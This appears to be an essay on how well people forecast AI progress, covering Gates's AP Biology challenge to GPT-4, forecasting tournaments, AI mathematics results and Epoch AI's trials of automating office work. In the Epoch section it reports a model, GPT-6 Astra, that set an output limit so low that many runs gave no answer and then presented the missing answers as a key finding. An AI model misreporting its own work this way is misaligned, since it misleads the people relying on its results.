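By 2025 there was some evidence that models could use medical knowledge outside exams. Gates told Microsoft Research that his foundation was funding many pilot projects in Africa. In some, a model advises pregnant women or people with symptoms of an infectious disease, while others help health workers. He thought a tool with the breadth of a local doctor was still some way off. The pilots apply existing medical knowledge, so they test a different skill from discovery.

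OpenAI turned to discovery more directly in April 2026, when OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced a model for biology and drug research. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* (2026), which describes a June update, gives the model's scores on tests that are closer to a scientist's work than an exam is. On medicinal chemistry, which includes how potent or toxic a compound will be and how to make it, GPT-Rosalind scored 27.5 percent, against 25.1 for GPT-5.5, the general model it builds on. On long analyses of realistic genetic data, it scored 21.6 percent, against 20.4. It did better at helping with real laboratory procedures, scoring 63.2 percent against 55.8. The data for that test were private, so contamination is not a concern.

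OpenAI designed these tests itself and reported no scores for human scientists, so a result of 27.5 percent could mean a weak model or a very hard test. The figures do show that models still had much to improve after AP Biology. More than three years after GPT-4 came within two questions of a perfect multiple-choice score on that exam, a specialised successor was still failing most of the medicinal-chemistry test.

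OpenAI says the drug maker Novo Nordisk is using GPT-Rosalind to analyse complex data and test hypotheses faster. This could help produce a medicine, but saving time in the early stages doesn't guarantee one. Drug companies also use AI systems built for narrower jobs, such as proposing molecules, but a success for one of those would not show that a language model can apply what it has learned from text.

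Drug approvals cannot yet show whether GPT-4's exam mark reflected an understanding of biology, because new drugs take so long to develop. According to OpenAI figures reported in Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026), it usually takes 10 to 15 years to get from finding a biological target to US approval, and only one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials is approved. At that pace, a drug that began with a target GPT-4 helped to find in 2023 would reach patients between 2033 and 2038.

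## What the episode says about the speed of AI progress

Gates expected OpenAI to need two or three years, and it needed about three months. His estimate was 8 to 12 times the actual time, or 4 to 6 times if it took six months, as he recalled in 2025. He was unusually well placed to judge, because he had been meeting OpenAI's team for six years and advised the leaders of its biggest investor. On the strongest reading of the episode, if someone with that much access could overestimate the time by so much, people with less access should expect AI to arrive much sooner than it seems to them.

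The wait was so short that a small delay would have changed the ratio considerably. One more month would have cut it by a quarter, to between 6 and 9, but that wouldn't have meant AI progress was a quarter slower. The larger problem is that the three months are counted from Gates's challenge, and OpenAI's work had begun well before that.

### What OpenAI already had in June 2022

GPT-4's system card, a document about the model's risks, says that GPT-4 "finished training in August of 2022", before the dinner in early September. OpenAI has not published the date on which training started, but a model of that size takes months to train, and the company has to gather the data and settle the design first. OpenAI was therefore almost certainly already building the model that met Gates's challenge when he set it.

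Its staff probably also had numerical reasons to expect a big improvement. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text, so lower is better. OpenAI trained a series of smaller models, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and fitted a curve to their results:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the final loss, C is the computing power used in training, and a, b and c are constants estimated from the small models. Because b is negative, the loss falls towards c as C grows. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the curve to predict its final loss, and the prediction was accurate. Before training ended, OpenAI also recorded predictions of how many short Python programming problems GPT-4 would solve. Most were close, though the model did worse than predicted on the easiest group of problems.

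Accurately forecasting a model's loss is not enough to predict its exam mark. OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities were still hard to predict, and it published no advance prediction for AP Biology, so its staff may not have known that GPT-4 would get a 5. But they knew that a much stronger model was coming, and Gates apparently did not. Even Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI's main partner, first encountered GPT-4 when Gates suggested trying a problem on it.

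The time between models is a better guide to how fast the technology was moving. GPT-3 came out in mid-2020 and GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, a little over two years later. If Gates imagined OpenAI starting from something like GPT-3 in June 2022 and building its successor, two or three years was a sensible estimate of how long that would take. His mistake would then have been to underestimate how much of the work OpenAI had already done.

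That is a limited defence, since people planning around a technology care about when it arrives, not when its makers began. Still, it suggests that a fairer measure of the surprise for people outside OpenAI is the time until GPT-4's public release in March 2023, nine months after the challenge. By that measure, Gates's estimate was too long by a factor of roughly three or four.

### How close models already were in biology

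Gates's essay describes the challenge as passing the exam, though he later said he had asked for a 5. If a pass was enough, OpenAI may have had a good enough model before he asked. GPT-3.5 got a 4 in AP Biology in OpenAI's published tests, which is comfortably a pass. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it wrote that the underlying GPT-3.5 model had finished training in early 2022. If that model could already pass, Gates underestimated what existing models could do as well as how quickly they would improve.

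The evidence for this is only suggestive. The version OpenAI tested was a ChatGPT snapshot fine-tuned on human feedback. ChatGPT did not come out until November 2022, so nobody can tell from this score what the earlier model would have got in June. OpenAI did find that such fine-tuning made little difference to GPT-4's results on multiple-choice exams. The same may have been true of GPT-3.5, but OpenAI didn't report the comparison.

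The choice of subject matters too. OpenAI tested both models on a range of AP exams, and their marks varied widely:

| AP exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Environmental Science | 5 | 5 |
| Biology | 4 | 5 |
| Chemistry | 2 | 4 |
| Calculus BC | 1 | 4 |
| English Literature and Composition | 2 | 2 |

The model behind the first ChatGPT would have met Gates's challenge if he had asked for a 5 in environmental science. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 would still have fallen short of a 5 in chemistry or calculus, and far short in English literature. With the same beliefs about AI, Gates could have looked far too cautious or reasonable depending on which exam he named.

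However, Gates did see a large advance. The move from a 4 to a 5 in AP Biology understates it because GPT-3.5 was already approaching the exam's top mark. On the biology olympiad exam that put GPT-4 in the top 1 percent, GPT-3.5 scored about half as many points and finished behind about two thirds of contestants.

### A remembered guess

It is also hard to say how wrong Gates was because he gave no probability. Someone who expects a task to take two or three years might still allow a 10 percent chance of success within three months. If Gates did, the result was a mild surprise, but if he would have put the chance at one in a thousand, he made a serious error of judgment. He also published no terms beforehand, such as which exam paper OpenAI should use or how it could prepare. He first published the estimate six months after seeing the result, as part of a story about being astonished.

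Stories like this one are more likely to reach the public when AI progresses faster than expected. Suppose fifty prominent people each set AI a test in 2022 and guessed that it would take two or three years. Even if their guesses were right on average, AI would pass a few of the tests early, and those few would make the best anecdotes. GeekWire repeated the contrast between "two or three years" and "just a few months" on the day Gates's essay came out. Reporters would have had much less to write about if OpenAI had met the challenge on schedule in early 2025.

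OpenAI could also choose which results Gates saw. He had said he would ignore the model until it could get a 5, so the company had good reason to wait until it was fairly confident before asking for a dinner. If GPT-4 had scored a 3 in private, he might never have heard about it. People retell the biology exam forecast more than his others, which have erred in both directions. He was too pessimistic in expecting a plateau after GPT-4 and too optimistic in expecting most errors to be fixed within two years.

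### Forecasts recorded in advance

*How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, opens with the complaint that almost everyone calls progress fast but few people measure how fast it was or whether anyone predicted it. Measuring this requires forecasts recorded in advance, including the ones that turned out wrong.

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, organised a set of forecasts in August 2021. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best score any AI system would have reached on four benchmarks by the end of June in each year from 2022 to 2025. One benchmark, MATH, consists of competition mathematics problems. Another, MMLU, is closer to Gates's exam, with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including biology. The other two tested computer vision, one on recognising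 actions in videos and the other on classifying images subtly altered to fool the system.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual best score |
|---|---:|---:|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters had also given ranges that they thought 90 percent likely to contain the answer, and both the MATH and the MMLU results fell outside them. They had expected models to score about 52 percent on MATH in June 2025. Models almost reached that score three years early, making in under a year the progress that the forecasters had expected to take nearly four. This documented error is about the same size as Gates's in the six-month version of his story.

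Steinhardt considered whether he had recruited poor forecasters. The prizes were small, averaging about $20 per person for each question, and the website limited how wide a range people could enter. But he had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, to predict the best MATH score in 2026 without those limits. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026. Luck played some part, since the 50.3 percent score was published on the day the 2022 forecasts came due. If it had come out a day later, the forecasters would have looked much better, though what models could do would have been almost the same. On the altered images, progress was slower than the forecasters had predicted.

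A larger exercise happened to coincide with Gates's challenge. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, as the notice for *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* records. It brought together 169 people, some of them experts on the risks in question and others "superforecasters", people with proven records of accurate prediction on all sorts of subjects. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that then occurred:

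| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---:|---:|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On average, the superforecasters gave these four outcomes a 9.7 percent chance and the experts gave them 24.6 percent. If each group had been well calibrated, most outcomes it considered that unlikely would not have happened, but all four did. The four misses are not independent, because a general improvement in language models would raise all the scores. Still, the forecasters gave probabilities, and the organisers fixed the questions in advance rather than choosing them afterwards for being surprising. The forecasts are therefore much better evidence than the dinner for the claim that informed people in 2022 underestimated how quickly AI would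 improve.

The same superforecasters and experts were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year directly from the air by 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. So the low AI forecasts did not come from a general habit of underrating new technology. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that accuracy on the short-term questions was not associated with any particular view of the long-term risks, so having foreseen the benchmark scores gives little extra reason to trust someone's forecasts for the rest of the century.

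Access to unreleased models distorted these contests, as it had Gates's guess. In a comment under *AI forecasting two years in*, someone who took part in both recalled sitting out the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's result "many months before the public". GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent, nearly 19 points above the best public result of June 2022. Part of what looked to outsiders like a sudden jump was due to the delay before results became public.

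### Radiologists

Forecasts can also predict AI progress sooner than it happens. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind language models, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Ten years later, medical schools are still training radiologists and hospitals are still hiring them. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had been thinking only of image analysis.

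Hinton had a point about image analysis, since within a few years of his remark programs could match specialists at finding particular diseases on particular kinds of scan. But radiologists also decide which scan a patient needs, compare it with the patient's history, talk to other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for the result. Hinton generalized from a task that researchers could turn into a test to a whole occupation, which has changed far more slowly. His remark, like the Gates dinner, is only one example, but both men may have been misled by the gap between passing tests and doing a job. Gates underestimated how soon a model would pass a test, and Hinton was too quick to expect that passing tests would make a profession unnecessary.

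### Mathematics and office work in late 2026

GPT-4 showed a weakness in mathematics at Gates's house, where it got one question "totally wrong". Four years later, AI is solving problems that had defeated mathematicians for generations. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems and people relying heavily on them solved dozens of open problems within a few months. In 2022, superforecasters had put the chance of an AI winning a gold medal in a mathematics contest for high-school students by mid-2025 at 2.3 percent.

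These results are less open to the charge of cherry-picking than Gates's story is. The Riemann hypothesis, which djbinder calls arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics, was famous long before anyone proved it, so nobody chose it afterwards to make AI look good. OpenAI also disclosed how many problems it tried before releasing its results in October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model solved or made progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems. Of those 372, 63 percent were full solutions, which is roughly 234 problems, or 6 percent of those attempted. Someone who saw only the successes would overestimate the model's reliability. But these were open research problems, and each result took on average about three hours of ordinary computing on OpenAI's premium service.

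Solving an open problem is also part of a mathematician's job, so AI progress cannot be divided simply into tests and work. A computer can check a finished proof, which is an advantage mathematics has over most work. Graders can similarly check an AP exam against an answer key and rubric. Much office work has no such standard, so someone has to judge whether the result is good.

Epoch AI tried to measure that sort of work by giving models tasks its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and grading the output as it would an employee's. In February 2026 one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to automate his own job and found that AI failed every task, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that by October the two leading models were meeting 65 percent of the requirements on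 average. They still counted this as failure because a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In one experiment GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22 percent of its runs could not return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was studying.

A second trial followed in November, with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models tested met the standard for employees, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The trial covers one small research organisation, and tasks from a warehouse or a law firm might give quite different results.

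Part of the gap arises because exams allow for errors that work often does not. On the study guide's scale for AP Biology, a candidate can lose about a sixth of the points and still get a 5. But if a report has ten parts and a model has a 90 percent chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, the whole report will be right only 35 percent of the time. Someone then has to find the errors, which may take as long as writing the report. At 99 percent per part, the whole report will be right 90 percent of the time. A model can therefore do well on exams for years while employers get little use from it, and then become useful quite quickly once its errors are rare enough.

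Hong and colleagues have already seen this happen with basic chart-making. They dropped it from the trial because Claude Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.
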